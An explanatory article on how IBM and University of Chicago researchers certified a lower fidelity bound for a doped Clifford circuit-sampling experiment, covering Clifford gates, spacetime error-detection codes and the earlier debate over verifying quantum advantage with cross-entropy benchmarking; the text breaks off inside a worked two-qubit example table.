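# How IBM and the University of Chicago verified a quantum circuit-sampling computation

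## What was announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

Doped Clifford sampling is a method for having a quantum computer perform a task that classical (ordinary) computers cannot feasibly reproduce, and for measuring how well it performed the task. Researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago announced the method on 30 July 2026. The measure is fidelity, a value from 0 to 1 for how closely the state that a quantum computer prepared matches the intended state. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) derived a fidelity of at least 0.349, at 95% confidence, for a circuit that they judge infeasible to simulate with current algorithms. They derived it without comparing the quantum computer's results with a correct answer calculated on a supercomputer.

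The task, called circuit sampling, has no practical use. A circuit is a fixed sequence of elementary operations, or gates, on qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A quantum computer runs the circuit, measures the qubits and returns a string of 0s and 1s. The string differs from run to run, and the task is only to produce strings with the right probabilities for that circuit. Researchers use circuit sampling because there is strong theoretical evidence that, for some families of circuits, the time a classical computer needs to do it grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

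### One paper, two circuits

The experiment exists in two versions with different circuits, and the announcements of July 2026 describe only the older one.

The first circuit had 70 qubits in a row. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), a consultant's analysis, reports that the problem was posted on 9 July on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where anyone may try to match a quantum result with classical methods. The paper followed as a preprint on 28 July, and the announcement came two days later. In its press release, IBM (2026) said the computation used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates (the operations that make the circuit hard to simulate), and took about 15 minutes. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research and one of the paper's authors, said that "we are now firmly in the quantum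 advantage era". IBM's blog post of the same day, *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, presented the result together with two others, from the firms Qedma and Algorithmiq. Those two results concern the simulation of physical systems and rely on different validation methods.

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) simulated the first circuit classically. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, they computed the probability of each of the 2,051 output strings IBM had published, using a method that exploits the open ends of the row. The IBM and Chicago researchers then closed the row into a ring, which removes this shortcut, and ran the experiment again with a new circuit. The later version of the paper reports the new circuit and lists twelve authors. They now include the three who simulated the first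 circuit. Hidetaka Manabe and Feng Pan are at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and Hanfeng Gu is at the chip company NVIDIA. Seven of the others work at IBM Research, and the remaining two, Bill Fefferman and Soumik Ghosh, are at the University of Chicago.

| | First circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the paper | first | later |
| Qubits in the computation | 70 | 64 |
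| Layout | open chain | closed ring |
| Depth (layers of two-qubit gates) | 70 | 73 |
| Two-qubit gates in the computation | 2,415 | 2,336 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Extra qubits for error checks | 27 | 12 |
| Two-qubit gates for error checks | 454 | 308 |
| Physical qubits in all | 97 | 76 |
| Share of runs kept | about 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in 2,600 |
| Output strings kept | 2,051 | 1,389 |
| Time on the quantum computer | 16.1 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
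| Minimum fidelity, 95% confidence | 0.284 | 0.349 |

The revised circuit is harder for the August method than the first, although it has fewer qubits and a third fewer T gates. The amount of computation that method needs depends on the circuit's shape and depth, not on the number of T gates. IBM's press release and blog and the University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* describe only the 70-qubit circuit.

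### What "quantum advantage" demands

IBM's definition of quantum advantage requires a computation beyond what classical computing can achieve alone and a result that people can rigorously validate. This is stricter than the loose usage of recent years, in which the term often meant only that a quantum computer did something faster. The University of Chicago likewise speaks of outperforming classical computers on "trusted computations".

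In the paper, Martiel and colleagues add that staying beyond the reach of classical computers also depends on suppressing noise, the small random disturbances that spoil some fraction of all gates. A noisy circuit can be easier to simulate than a perfect one, because a classical program may ignore much of the fine structure that noise would have washed out. If an experiment grows without becoming less noisy, classical computers may therefore be able to simulate it again.

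The requirement of classical hardness can only be met provisionally, unlike the requirement of trust. Calling a circuit infeasible to simulate is a claim about the algorithms and hardware people have tried, and the researchers expect the simulation time for their particular circuit to change as both improve. For the first circuit, the claim held for a few weeks after the announcement. In August, Manabe and colleagues used the circuit's exact probabilities to calculate a score that, given some assumptions about the noise, is compatible with the reported minimum fidelity of 0.284. Their calculation meant that the circuit no longer counted as classically infeasible, but it also provided a second line of evidence that the machine had run the circuit properly. PostQuantum noted at the time of the announcement that the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists such results as candidates, not as settled cases.

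### Qubits, gates and samples

A qubit is a physical system with two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. In the machine used here, each qubit is a small superconducting circuit on a chip. Unlike a bit, a qubit can be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition and gives 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|².

With several qubits, every possible string of 0s and 1s has its own amplitude. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and 64 qubits have 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Storing that many at eight bytes each would take nearly 150 billion gigabytes, so nobody simulates such a circuit by storing the full state and updating it.

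A gate changes the amplitudes in a definite, reversible way. The Hadamard gate, H, acts on one qubit and turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. CZ, the two-qubit gate in both circuits, reverses the sign of the amplitude of |11⟩ and leaves the others unchanged. CZ gates with single-qubit gates between them entangle the qubits, so their joint state can no longer be described by giving a separate state for each qubit.

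Gates on different qubits can run at the same time, so a circuit is divided into layers, and the number of layers is its depth. In this experiment, only layers of CZ gates count towards the depth. Each qubit interacts with the neighbour on one side in one layer and the neighbour on the other side in the next, so a diagram of the circuit looks like a brick wall. On the ring of 64 qubits, every layer has 32 CZ gates, and 73 layers make the 2,336 in the table. The open chain of 70 qubits alternates between layers of 35 and 34 gates, because in every second layer the two end qubits have no partner.

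At the end of each run, the machine measures every qubit and gets one random string of bits, called a sample, which is 64 bits long for the revised circuit. The probability of each string is the squared size of its amplitude, but the experimenters cannot read the amplitudes off the machine. To get another sample, they must prepare the whole state again. With 1,389 samples from 2⁶⁴ possible strings, almost certainly no string occurs twice, so counting how often each one appears is useless as a test.

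### What a fidelity of 0.349 means

A perfect machine would prepare a state |ψ⟩. A real machine makes different errors in different runs, so its output is a statistical mixture of states, described by a matrix ρ. The fidelity, F = ⟨ψ|ρ|ψ⟩, is the probability that an ideal test for |ψ⟩ would come out positive on that output. A perfect machine has a fidelity of 1. A 64-qubit machine that had lost all trace of the computation, and returned every string with equal probability, would have a fidelity of 1/2⁶⁴, about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

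Against that background, a fidelity of 0.349 is high, although it looks low compared with the accuracy of an ordinary computer. It is also a lower bound, so the true fidelity may be higher. PostQuantum cautions that the first circuit's 0.284 does not mean 72% of the runs contained undetected errors, because the figure is a lower bound on how closely two states match, not a success rate for single runs.

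The "95% confidence" covers only statistical error. The minimum comes from a measured quantity and a simulated one, each with some sampling uncertainty, and the researchers use the pessimistic end of both ranges. The confidence level does not cover errors in their assumptions about the noise, and more data of the same sort would not correct a wrong assumption. The researchers call the minimum a device-dependent certificate, meaning that it relies on facts about how the quantum computer behaves as well as on the output strings.

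### Pauli operators, Clifford gates and the T gate

Physicists picture the state of one qubit as a point on a sphere, with |0⟩ at the north pole and |1⟩ at the south pole. The Z axis runs through the poles, and the X and Y axes lie in the plane of the equator, at right angles to each other. The three Pauli operators X, Y and Z are half-turns about these axes. X exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩, as a NOT gate exchanges 0 and 1. Z leaves |0⟩ unchanged and reverses the sign of |1⟩. Y does both, up to a constant factor.

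These operators can describe errors. An unwanted X is a bit flip, and an unwanted Z is a sign flip, which has no counterpart in classical bits. Each Pauli operator also represents a measurement with two possible results, +1 and −1. The result is certain to be +1 exactly when the operator leaves the state unchanged. For example, Z leaves |0⟩ unchanged, so measuring Z on |0⟩ always gives +1.

Applying X and then Z gives the same result as applying Z and then X, except for a minus sign. Operators related in this way anticommute, as do any two different Pauli operators on the same qubit. Operators commute if their order makes no difference. A Pauli string lists one operator for each qubit. For example, X⊗Z means X on the first qubit and Z on the second, and the letter I marks a qubit on which nothing happens. Two strings anticommute if their operators anticommute on an odd number of qubits. If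 that number is even, the minus signs cancel and the strings commute.

A Clifford gate turns Pauli strings into Pauli strings, meaning that applying a Pauli string and then the gate has the same effect as applying the gate first and then a Pauli string, possibly a different one. For example, the gate S, a quarter-turn about the Z axis, turns X into Y because applying X and then S has the same effect as applying S and then Y. S leaves Z unchanged. H exchanges X and Z. CZ turns an X on one of its qubits into an X on that qubit and a Z on the other, and it leaves a Z on either qubit unchanged. A Clifford circuit contains only Clifford gates.

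The T gate also rotates about the Z axis, but by an eighth of a turn. A quarter-turn carries the X axis of the sphere onto the Y axis, while an eighth of a turn stops halfway between them. T therefore turns X into (X + Y)/√2, and because this is a sum of two Pauli operators rather than a single one, T is not a Clifford gate. A laptop can simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates, but circuits that also contain T gates may be too hard for a supercomputer.

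### Stabilizer states, and why Clifford circuits are easy

Two qubits that are both in the state |0⟩ can be described by the Pauli strings that leave their state unchanged, instead of by amplitudes. Z⊗I and I⊗Z both do this, and no other two-qubit state has the value +1 for both. Applying H to each qubit turns Z into X, so the two strings become X⊗I and I⊗X. Applying CZ then puts a Z on the other qubit in each string, which gives X⊗Z and Z⊗X.

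That completely describes the final state, and finding it did not require tracking four amplitudes through the circuit. In amplitudes, the state is (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩)/2, and one can check by hand that X⊗Z leaves it unchanged. The Z reverses the signs of the terms whose second bit is 1, the X flips the first bit of every term, and the result is the same four terms with the same signs. The state is entangled, and measuring both qubits gives each of the four possible strings with probability one quarter.

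States that can be described in this way are called stabilizer states, and the strings that leave them unchanged are their stabilizers. Every Clifford circuit that starts from all zeros ends in a stabilizer state. A list of n strings, each with n letters and a plus or minus sign, is enough to describe such a state of n qubits. For 64 qubits, the list takes up about one kilobyte, while the amplitudes would need 150 billion gigabytes. Each gate changes only the letters for the one or two qubits it acts on, so a program can run through thousands of gates in a moment and then draw samples from the list. This is the Gottesman–Knill theorem of 1998. Since Clifford circuits can produce as much entanglement as any others, the theorem shows that entanglement alone does not make a quantum computation hard to simulate.

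T gates make the list harder to update. If a string on it has an X or a Y where a T gate acts, the string becomes a sum of two strings. The next T gate may split each of those, so after ten T gates the sum can have 1,024 terms. With 314 T gates on 64 qubits, the sums can include a vast number of the 4⁶⁴ possible strings. Better methods slow this growth, but the known methods based on counting T gates still need exponentially more computation as the number of T gates grows. For other methods, including the one used in the August simulation, the amount of computation depends on the circuit's entanglement or layout instead.

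This contrast gives the method its name. Doping means inserting T gates, or other rotations about the Z axis, into a Clifford circuit. The circuit before doping is the reference circuit. Because it ends in a stabilizer state, experimenters know which Pauli strings should have the value +1, and they can measure its fidelity by testing a random selection of them. When the doped circuit has many T gates, nobody can measure its fidelity directly, so Martiel and colleagues infer a minimum from the reference circuit's fidelity and from a limit on how much the T gates could reduce it.

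### Detecting errors

That inference works only if the reference circuit has a reasonably high fidelity. On present hardware, a circuit with more than two thousand CZ gates does not reach that fidelity unless something removes the effects of noise.

Engineers protect classical data by storing extra copies. With two copies of a bit, they can detect an error because the copies disagree if one has flipped, but they can't tell which copy is wrong. A third copy lets them correct the error too, by taking the majority value. Neither method works directly on quantum data, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring the data partway through a computation would destroy the superposition.

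Stabilizers offer a way around this problem. Measuring X⊗Z on the two-qubit state above always gives +1. If noise applies a stray Z to the first qubit, the value becomes −1, because Z anticommutes with X. An experimenter can detect this change by coupling an extra qubit to each of the two data qubits with one gate, then measuring the extra qubit. The result is 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, and it reveals nothing else about the data. This arrangement is called a check. The experiment's checks work on the same principle, but they test for errors at many moments during the circuit, not only at the end.

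A single check misses some errors. In the example, a stray Z on the second qubit commutes with X⊗Z, so it passes the check even though it ruins the state. Other errors pass and do no damage. If noise applied X⊗Z itself, the check would give 0 and the state would still be correct, because X⊗Z is one of its stabilizers. An error that passes the checks and leaves the reference circuit's output state unchanged is called a harmless fault. These faults still matter because they may do damage once the T gates are added. The minimum fidelity depends partly on how rare they are.

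The results of all the checks in one run make up the syndrome, which has 27 bits for the first circuit and 12 for the revised one. The researchers keep a run only if every bit is 0, a procedure called post-selection. In a run without errors, the checks all give 0 whatever the output string is, so discarding the other runs does not bias the probabilities towards particular strings. But post-selection requires many more runs. According to PostQuantum, the first circuit took about 3.5 million runs to produce the 2,051 strings that were kept.

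Post-selection detects errors but does not correct them. A machine with error correction uses the syndrome to identify which error has occurred, compensates for it and continues, which requires enough checks to tell the likely errors apart. The paper uses the term detection throughout its description of the experiment. IBM's press release, however, called the technique "a new error correction method" and the data qubits "logical qubits", a term many readers will associate with machines that correct their own errors. PostQuantum fairly objects that these are data qubits with error detection, not the fault-tolerant logical qubits assumed in estimates for code-breaking quantum computers.

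The difference between correcting errors and only detecting them matters most for larger circuits. Error correction in principle lets a machine with good enough parts run for as long as one likes. When errors are only detected, each added gate makes it more likely that a run will have to be discarded, and Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot scale indefinitely for this reason. About one run in 2,600 of the revised circuit passes all its checks. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate, a circuit with twice as many places for them to occur would pass about once in seven million runs.

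## Why earlier circuit-sampling results were hard to check

The best-known earlier claims of quantum advantage rest on random circuit sampling, in which the experimenters choose the gates of the circuit at random. Boixo, Isakov and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices*, argued that about fifty superconducting qubits, without error correction, could take this task beyond classical computers. ("Quantum supremacy" is an older name for quantum advantage.)

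A random circuit has no pattern that a classical program could use as a shortcut, so the task is hard and the result is also hard to check. When a quantum computer factors a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. A sampled string can't be checked this way, because almost any string can occur.

### Why the strings alone are not enough

Ideally, a checker would need only the strings and a description of the circuit. Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018), in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, proved that such a check takes an impractical number of strings, even for a tester who knows the exact probability of every string and has unlimited computing power. The tester must accept a correct device at least two times in three, and reject just as reliably any device whose probabilities differ from the correct ones by more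 than a fixed total amount. For random circuits of n qubits, the number of strings needed grows at least as fast as 2^(n/4), which doubles with every four added qubits.

Suppose a faulty 64-qubit machine returns only half of all possible strings, each twice as often as it should, and nobody outside knows which half. No single string is evidence of the fault, since a correct machine might also have returned it. The only sign is that strings repeat twice as often as they should, and repeats start to appear only after about √(2⁶⁴), or four billion, strings. At the rate of the revised experiment, collecting that many would take about 85 years.

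The obstacle is the flatness of the distribution, meaning that no string has more than a tiny share of the probability. Flatness does not by itself make a distribution hard to produce. A laptop can produce uniformly random strings, and certifying those from samples is just as impractical. But Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues point out that the standard proofs of classical hardness rely on the same flatness, so experimenters cannot give it up without losing those proofs. They have to test something less than the whole distribution, or assume something about the machine. (Some researchers are trying to hide one unusually likely string in a circuit that otherwise looks random.)

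### Linear cross-entropy benchmarking

Since 2019, most experimenters have relied on a single score, linear cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB). Someone simulates the circuit on a classical computer, finds the ideal probability of each string that the quantum computer returned, and calculates

F = 2ⁿ × (mean ideal probability of the samples) − 1.

The score works because a random circuit produces some strings with higher probability than others. If w is a string's probability multiplied by 2ⁿ, the average w over all strings is 1. In a deep enough random circuit, the share of strings with a given w is proportional to e^(−w), which is called the Porter–Thomas distribution. Many strings therefore have a w well below the average, and a few have one several times above it.

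Guessing strings uniformly gives an average w of 1, and so a score of 0. A perfect machine returns each string in proportion to its probability, so w among its samples follows the density w·e^(−w). The average is then the integral of w²·e^(−w) from zero to infinity, which is 2, and the score is 1. Although 63% of all strings have a below-average probability, a perfect machine returns one of them only 26% of the time.

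A noisy machine scores between 0 and 1. If it samples correctly in a fraction F of its runs and returns uniformly random strings in the rest, the average w is 2F + (1 − F), or 1 + F, and the score is F. This is why experimenters read the score as an estimate of fidelity.

At low fidelity, the average of w over N samples has a standard error of about 1/√N. A fidelity of 0.2% raises the average from 1 to 1.002. With 250,000 samples, the standard error is also 0.002, so the increase is no larger than the noise. To make the increase five times the standard error, the experimenters need (5/0.002)², or 6.25 million, samples. Halving the fidelity quadruples that number. At a fidelity of 35%, a few hundred samples would be enough.

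These numbers are manageable because XEB tests one average and not the whole distribution, but this also lets some wrong distributions pass. The faulty machine in the example above would score close to 1 even though it never returns half of the strings.

XEB has a worse drawback for anyone who wants to demonstrate quantum advantage, because its formula contains the ideal probabilities, and finding them means simulating the circuit. In *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019), Google's team reported that fully simulating its random circuits on one large cloud server took 111 seconds for 32 qubits and 8,213 seconds for 38 qubits, slightly more than a doubling for each added qubit. Once a circuit is too hard for any classical computer to simulate, nobody can calculate its score.

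### How Google estimated its score in 2019

In *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor*, Arute, Arya and colleagues (2019) reported that Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip took about 200 seconds to produce a million strings from one random circuit. They estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10,000 years. Each of the hardest circuits had 430 two-qubit gates and 20 cycles, with a layer of random single-qubit gates and a layer of two-qubit gates in each cycle.

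Google's team could not score these circuits, so it ran simplified versions of them. It reasoned that fidelity depends mostly on the number and quality of the gates, while the amount of computation needed to simulate a circuit depends heavily on how the gates connect the qubits. Removing a few well-chosen gates should therefore make the circuit much easier to simulate and barely change the fidelity.

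Google's team drew a line across the chip that split the qubits into two groups. Of the 430 two-qubit gates, 35 crossed the line. In a "patch" circuit, the team left out all 35, so the two groups never interacted and a classical computer could score each one separately. The team multiplied the two scores to estimate the score for the whole chip. In an "elided" circuit, the team left out only 22 of the crossing gates, those in the earliest cycles. The two groups still became entangled, but few enough gates connected them that Google's computers could simulate the circuit.

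For circuits of up to 38 qubits and 14 cycles, the team could also score the full versions. Elided circuits scored on average 1.01 times as high as full ones, with a spread of 5%, and patch circuits typically scored within 5% of the full ones. The team also predicted the fidelities of the patch circuits by multiplying the separately measured success rates of all their gates and measurements. These predictions agreed with the measured fidelities to within 10–20%.

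At the full size of 53 qubits and 20 cycles, ten elided circuits with three million strings each gave a fidelity of 0.00224 ± 0.00021, meaning that the chip's strings were on average about 0.2% more probable than random guesses. The small-scale comparisons are good evidence that leaving out gates barely changes the fidelity, but they could not rule out an effect that appears only in the largest, fully connected circuits, which nobody could score at the time.

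### Later experiments and mirror benchmarking

In *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021), Wu, Bao and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) sampled circuits with up to 56 qubits and 20 cycles. They estimated that these circuits would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to simulate as Google's. The scores were even lower, about 0.0007 for 56 qubits and 0.0004 for a later circuit with 60. Google has since repeated the experiment with 70 qubits, and USTC with 83.

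In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), Dominik Hangleiter, the physicist who led the 2018 work on certification, reviews how these groups obtained their scores. All of them extrapolated, either from smaller circuits or from circuits of the same size with a simpler structure. Google's team also scored the hard circuit's strings using the probabilities of a modified, easier circuit instead of the ideal ones. The true score is itself only a stand-in for fidelity, so Hangleiter calls the resulting evidence "a proxy of a proxy".

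Quantinuum, a company whose machines use trapped ions as qubits, instead used mirror benchmarking for its experiments with 56 and 98 qubits. In this method, the quantum computer runs a circuit and then its inverse, which undoes the gates in reverse order. A perfect machine would always return to all zeros, so the share of runs that do indicates how much error noise has introduced, without anyone having to simulate the circuit. The reported fidelities are around 10% for these machines and roughly 0.1% for the superconducting ones.

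Mirror benchmarking, however, measures a round trip through the circuit and back, not the one-way circuit that produces the samples. Martiel and colleagues list the assumptions needed to infer the one-way circuit's performance from the round trip: the noise must not depend on earlier events or on which gates the machine applies, and it must be uniform across each layer. If the return half of the circuit happens to undo an error from the outward half, for instance, the machine appears better than it is.

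### How classical computers caught up

Classical simulation turned out to take far less than the 10,000 years Google had estimated. According to Hangleiter, a classical simulation matched the 2019 experiment's score about two years later, and newer programs can match its samples within minutes. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), a critical analysis, reports that several groups' algorithms run ten billion times as fast as those Google used for its estimate.

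The experiment's low fidelity made it easier to imitate classically. A program can match a score of 0.002 by simulating the circuit very roughly, which takes much less computation than simulating it accurately. But scoring the quantum computer's own strings requires accurate ideal probabilities, however noisy the machine was. Classical computers can therefore probably imitate a noisy sampling experiment before they can check it.

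Researchers later calculated the true score for the 2019 experiment, and it agreed with Google's estimate within the error bars. This is the most direct evidence that the extrapolation was sound. But the calculation was possible only once classical computers could simulate the circuit, and by then the claim of advantage no longer held.

As far as Hangleiter knows, no one has simulated any other experiment in the series, although it may be possible to simulate the 56-qubit USTC circuit. By one estimate, that would take a few days on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs).

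### When the score tracks the fidelity

Even an exactly calculated score can differ from the fidelity. A Z error on one qubit just before measurement reverses the signs of half the amplitudes, which for a typical random circuit brings the fidelity of that run close to zero. But those signs don't affect the probabilities of the strings, so the score stays the same. Errors slightly earlier in the circuit can also make the score differ from the fidelity, though by less.

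Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, worked out when the linear cross-entropy score is close to the fidelity. The errors must be independent and evenly distributed over the circuit, and the error rate multiplied by the number of qubits must be small. Under these conditions, they expected the score to overstate the fidelity by only a few per cent in the experiments up to 2021. They stressed that experimenters have to check separately that the errors are independent. When errors cluster in one part of the circuit, a second error often lowers the score only slightly more, and two errors in a row may cancel.

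Later work found that the XEB score tracks fidelity only when noise is below a sharp threshold. In a circuit with n qubits, d layers and an error probability of ε per qubit per layer, fidelity falls roughly as e^(−εnd). The score falls at the same rate when ε is below c/n, where c is a constant that depends on the circuit's layout and gates. Above that threshold, the score falls only as e^(−κd), where κ no longer grows with the number of qubits. Fidelity still falls at its original, faster rate, so the gap between the two widens exponentially with depth. According to Hangleiter, Google's 2019 experiment was right at the threshold, and its later one was well below it.

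All this depends on a model of the noise. Experimenters support the model with extensive tests of single gates, gates running in parallel and larger circuits. These tests can show that the noise fits the model in the circuits they cover, but they do not measure the hard circuit itself.

### High scores without running the circuit

If clustered errors lower the fidelity much more than the score, a classical program can exploit this by introducing such errors on purpose. Gao and colleagues designed one that omits a few two-qubit gates so that the circuit splits into separate pieces, simulates each piece and combines the results. On a single GPU, it took a few seconds to reach 2–12% of the scores in the leading experiments of the time, even though its output bears almost no relation to the full quantum state.

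The program benefits from how scores combine. Suppose a circuit consists of two unconnected halves, each with a score of 0.01 and a fidelity of 0.01. The fidelity of the whole is the product, 0.0001, but its score is (1 + 0.01)² − 1, or about 0.02, which is higher than the score of either half. The program also has the probabilities from its own rough simulation, so it can improve its score by returning mainly the strings it ranks most likely. A quantum computer cannot do this because it produces only samples, not their probabilities.

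Gao and colleagues' program reached only 12% of the quantum computer's score. But they found that the program's score falls less than a noisy quantum computer's as the number of qubits grows, unless the gates improve too. Building larger quantum computers without better gates would therefore favor the classical program.

Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, showed that getting a high score is hard for classical computers, assuming that no efficient algorithm can estimate the probability of a given string even slightly better than always guessing 1/2ⁿ. According to *Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking* (2024), researchers have since disproved that assumption for circuits whose depth grows more slowly than the number of qubits. Aaronson and Gunn's argument therefore no longer applies to those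 circuits, although disproving the assumption does not provide a program that beats the experiments.

### What defenders of the experiments reply

Hangleiter argues that quantum advantage has been achieved despite these difficulties. Hangleiter first made the argument in a series of posts on the blog Quantum Frontiers (2026), after informally polling quantum-computing researchers and finding that fewer than half agreed. Many had lost interest after the simulation of Google's first circuit and had not followed the later experiments.

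The main defence of XEB is that independent estimates extrapolated from smaller circuits, simplified circuits and the error rates of single gates all give about the same value. They could all be wrong in the same way only if something changed at exactly the point where the circuit becomes hard. Hangleiter compares this reasoning with the discovery of the Higgs boson, which also depended on models of the detector and extensive statistical processing. The agreement is a strong argument against accidental error, but it carries less weight with someone who suspects the experimenters of cheating or wants evidence from the hard circuit itself.

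Hangleiter compares how quickly the scores of spoofing programs and quantum computers fall with circuit depth. On the Google and USTC circuits, the score of the best program of the Gao type falls at a rate κ of 0.4 to 0.5 per layer, while the quantum computers' scores fall at a rate of 0.2 to 0.4. Over 20 layers, a rate of 0.45 would leave a score of about 0.0001, and a rate of 0.3 would leave about 0.0025. The quantum computers are therefore ahead for now. A better program could overtake them, and nobody has proved a limit on how good such programs can become.

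Other critics point out that efficient classical algorithms can sample these circuits if the error rate per gate stays constant as the circuits grow. Hangleiter replies that engineers have reduced error rates from one generation of machines to the next, quickly enough to keep the fidelity at around 0.1% as the circuits grew.

The defence also changes what the experiments claim. Hangleiter prefers to define the task by the quantum state rather than the score. The machine must prepare a state of a given fidelity, and someone must be able to choose afterwards which Pauli operator to measure on each qubit. The second condition matters because, for a typical random circuit, there is a state with a fidelity of about π/4, or 0.79, whose measured strings are uniformly random. This state has the right phases but amplitudes of equal size, and a laptop could produce the same strings. Ordinary noise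 is very unlikely to create such a state, but high fidelity alone does not rule it out. Most of the experiments measured their hard circuits in only one way, so readers have to trust that other measurements would have worked equally well.

Hangleiter likens the situation to the 1980s experiments on Bell's inequality, a limit on local classical explanations that quantum systems can exceed. Few physicists doubted the results, although it took decades to close the remaining loopholes. Hangleiter considers verification the biggest weakness of circuit sampling and proposes circuits with built-in symmetries, which are operators that leave the correct state unchanged. Experimenters can measure these operators directly, as they can with stabilizers.

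Hangleiter includes doped Clifford sampling among his examples, but thinks its practical advantage has yet to be shown because the first circuit has been simulated. The reference circuit, like Google's elided circuits, is an easier version of the hard circuit. Google's team assumed that its elided and full circuits would have nearly the same fidelity and tested this on smaller circuits, whereas Martiel and colleagues calculate how much the T gates could reduce fidelity.

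## Building the circuit: error checks first, then T gates

That calculation depends on the order in which Martiel and colleagues build the circuit. They generate a random Clifford circuit, add error checks to it, and then insert T gates only where a T gate cannot change the result of any check. The reference circuit and the doped circuit therefore have the same checks, which detect the same errors in both.

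### The Clifford skeleton

The construction starts with a Clifford circuit without checks, called the skeleton. Every qubit starts in |0⟩ and goes through an H gate. The alternating layers of CZ gates follow. After each CZ layer, every qubit goes through either √X (a quarter-turn about the X axis) or S followed by √X. A coin toss decides between the two, separately for each qubit in each layer.

CZ gates all commute, and applying the same CZ twice undoes it, so without these single-qubit gates the 73 alternating layers would reduce to one. The √X gates prevent this. A Z on one qubit passes through a CZ without spreading, but the next √X turns it into a Y (up to a sign), and the CZ after that adds a Z on the neighbouring qubit. Each further layer extends the Pauli string by one qubit at each end, so a single operator spreads around the whole ring of 64 in just over 32 layers. The random S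 gates determine whether an X along the way stays an X or becomes a Z, so the path is different in every circuit.

A last layer of single-qubit Clifford gates turns the output into a graph state. One can make such a state directly from a graph with a point for each qubit by preparing every qubit in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and applying a CZ gate to each pair whose points are joined by a line. For example, a graph of two points joined by a line gives the state with the stabilizers X⊗Z and Z⊗X. Measuring a graph state gives every bit string with the same probability, so a random number generator could produce the reference circuit's samples. Adding the T gates makes the probabilities uneven.

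On a ring of n qubits, n layers of CZ gates are enough to prepare any graph state, and the revised circuit has 73 layers for 64 qubits. To test how entangled the circuit's skeleton is, Martiel and colleagues randomly divided the qubits into two groups 100 million times and calculated the entanglement between the groups each time. The lowest value was 27, out of a possible 32.

### Checks that extend through the circuit

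A conventional quantum code spreads each qubit of data over several physical qubits, and the machine repeatedly measures the code's stabilizers, which takes many extra qubits and gates. A spacetime code needs fewer because it uses relationships that already exist within the circuit. *Spacetime codes of Clifford circuits* (Delfosse and Paetznick, 2023) helped develop the theory. *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes* (Martiel and Javadi-Abhari, 2025) turned it into a method for present-day hardware, where each qubit can interact with only a few others.

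A circuit diagram shows each qubit as a line interrupted by gates, and the segments between gates are called wires. A spacetime code treats every wire as if it were a separate qubit. Xiao, Hangleiter and colleagues describe the conversion in *In-situ benchmarking of fault-tolerant quantum circuits. I. Clifford circuits* (2026). A circuit with n qubits and L layers becomes a code with n(L + 1) qubits, with one row before the circuit, one after it, and one between each pair of successive layers. Any Pauli error during the computation is then an error on these imaginary qubits, and the code describes how it affects the output and which checks detect it.

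A check is a set of Pauli operators on selected wires. Applying all of them during the computation would leave the final state unchanged.

The extra qubit, called an ancilla, lets a single run compare these two cases. It starts in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. At each selected wire, a two-qubit gate applies the Pauli operator to the data qubit only in the part of the superposition where the ancilla is |1⟩. In a run without errors, both parts leave the data in the same state, so the ancilla ends as it began and its measurement gives 0. If an error anticommutes with the check's operators, the two parts end with opposite signs. The ancilla is then in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and its measurement gives 1.

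To find out whether a set of operators forms a valid check, a program traces each one back to the start of the circuit. For an operator P on some wire, let B(P) be the Pauli string that would have the same effect if the machine applied it to the input instead. The operators P₁ to Pₖ form a valid check for every possible input if

B(P₁) × B(P₂) × … × B(Pₖ) = I.

Here I is the string that does nothing. This experiment always starts with all qubits in |0⟩, which Z leaves unchanged, so the product can be any string of Zs and Is. A minus sign in front of the product would only swap the meanings of the results 0 and 1. Only the X parts of the back-propagated strings have to cancel, which halves the number of equations a check must satisfy.

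### An example with two qubits

Suppose two qubits start in |0⟩ and go through four layers: H on both, CZ, H on both again, and another CZ. At the end, each qubit is in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The stabilizers of this state are X₁ and X₂, where the subscript gives the qubit. An ancilla coupled to qubit 1 after the last CZ can check X₁.

Tracing X₁ backwards through the last CZ gives X₁Z₂. The H gates exchange X and Z, which gives Z₁X₂. At the first CZ, Z₁ stays the same and X₂ becomes Z₁X₂. The two Zs on qubit 1 cancel, leaving X₂. The first H gates turn this into Z₂, which leaves the input |00⟩ unchanged, so the check is valid.

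Together, these operators form the check's detecting operator, which Martiel and colleagues call the back-cumulant. It has one letter for each wire of the circuit. The check detects an error exactly when the error anticommutes with this operator.

| Position in the circuit | Detecting operator | Errors detected on qubit 1 | Errors detected on qubit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Z₂ | none | X, Y |
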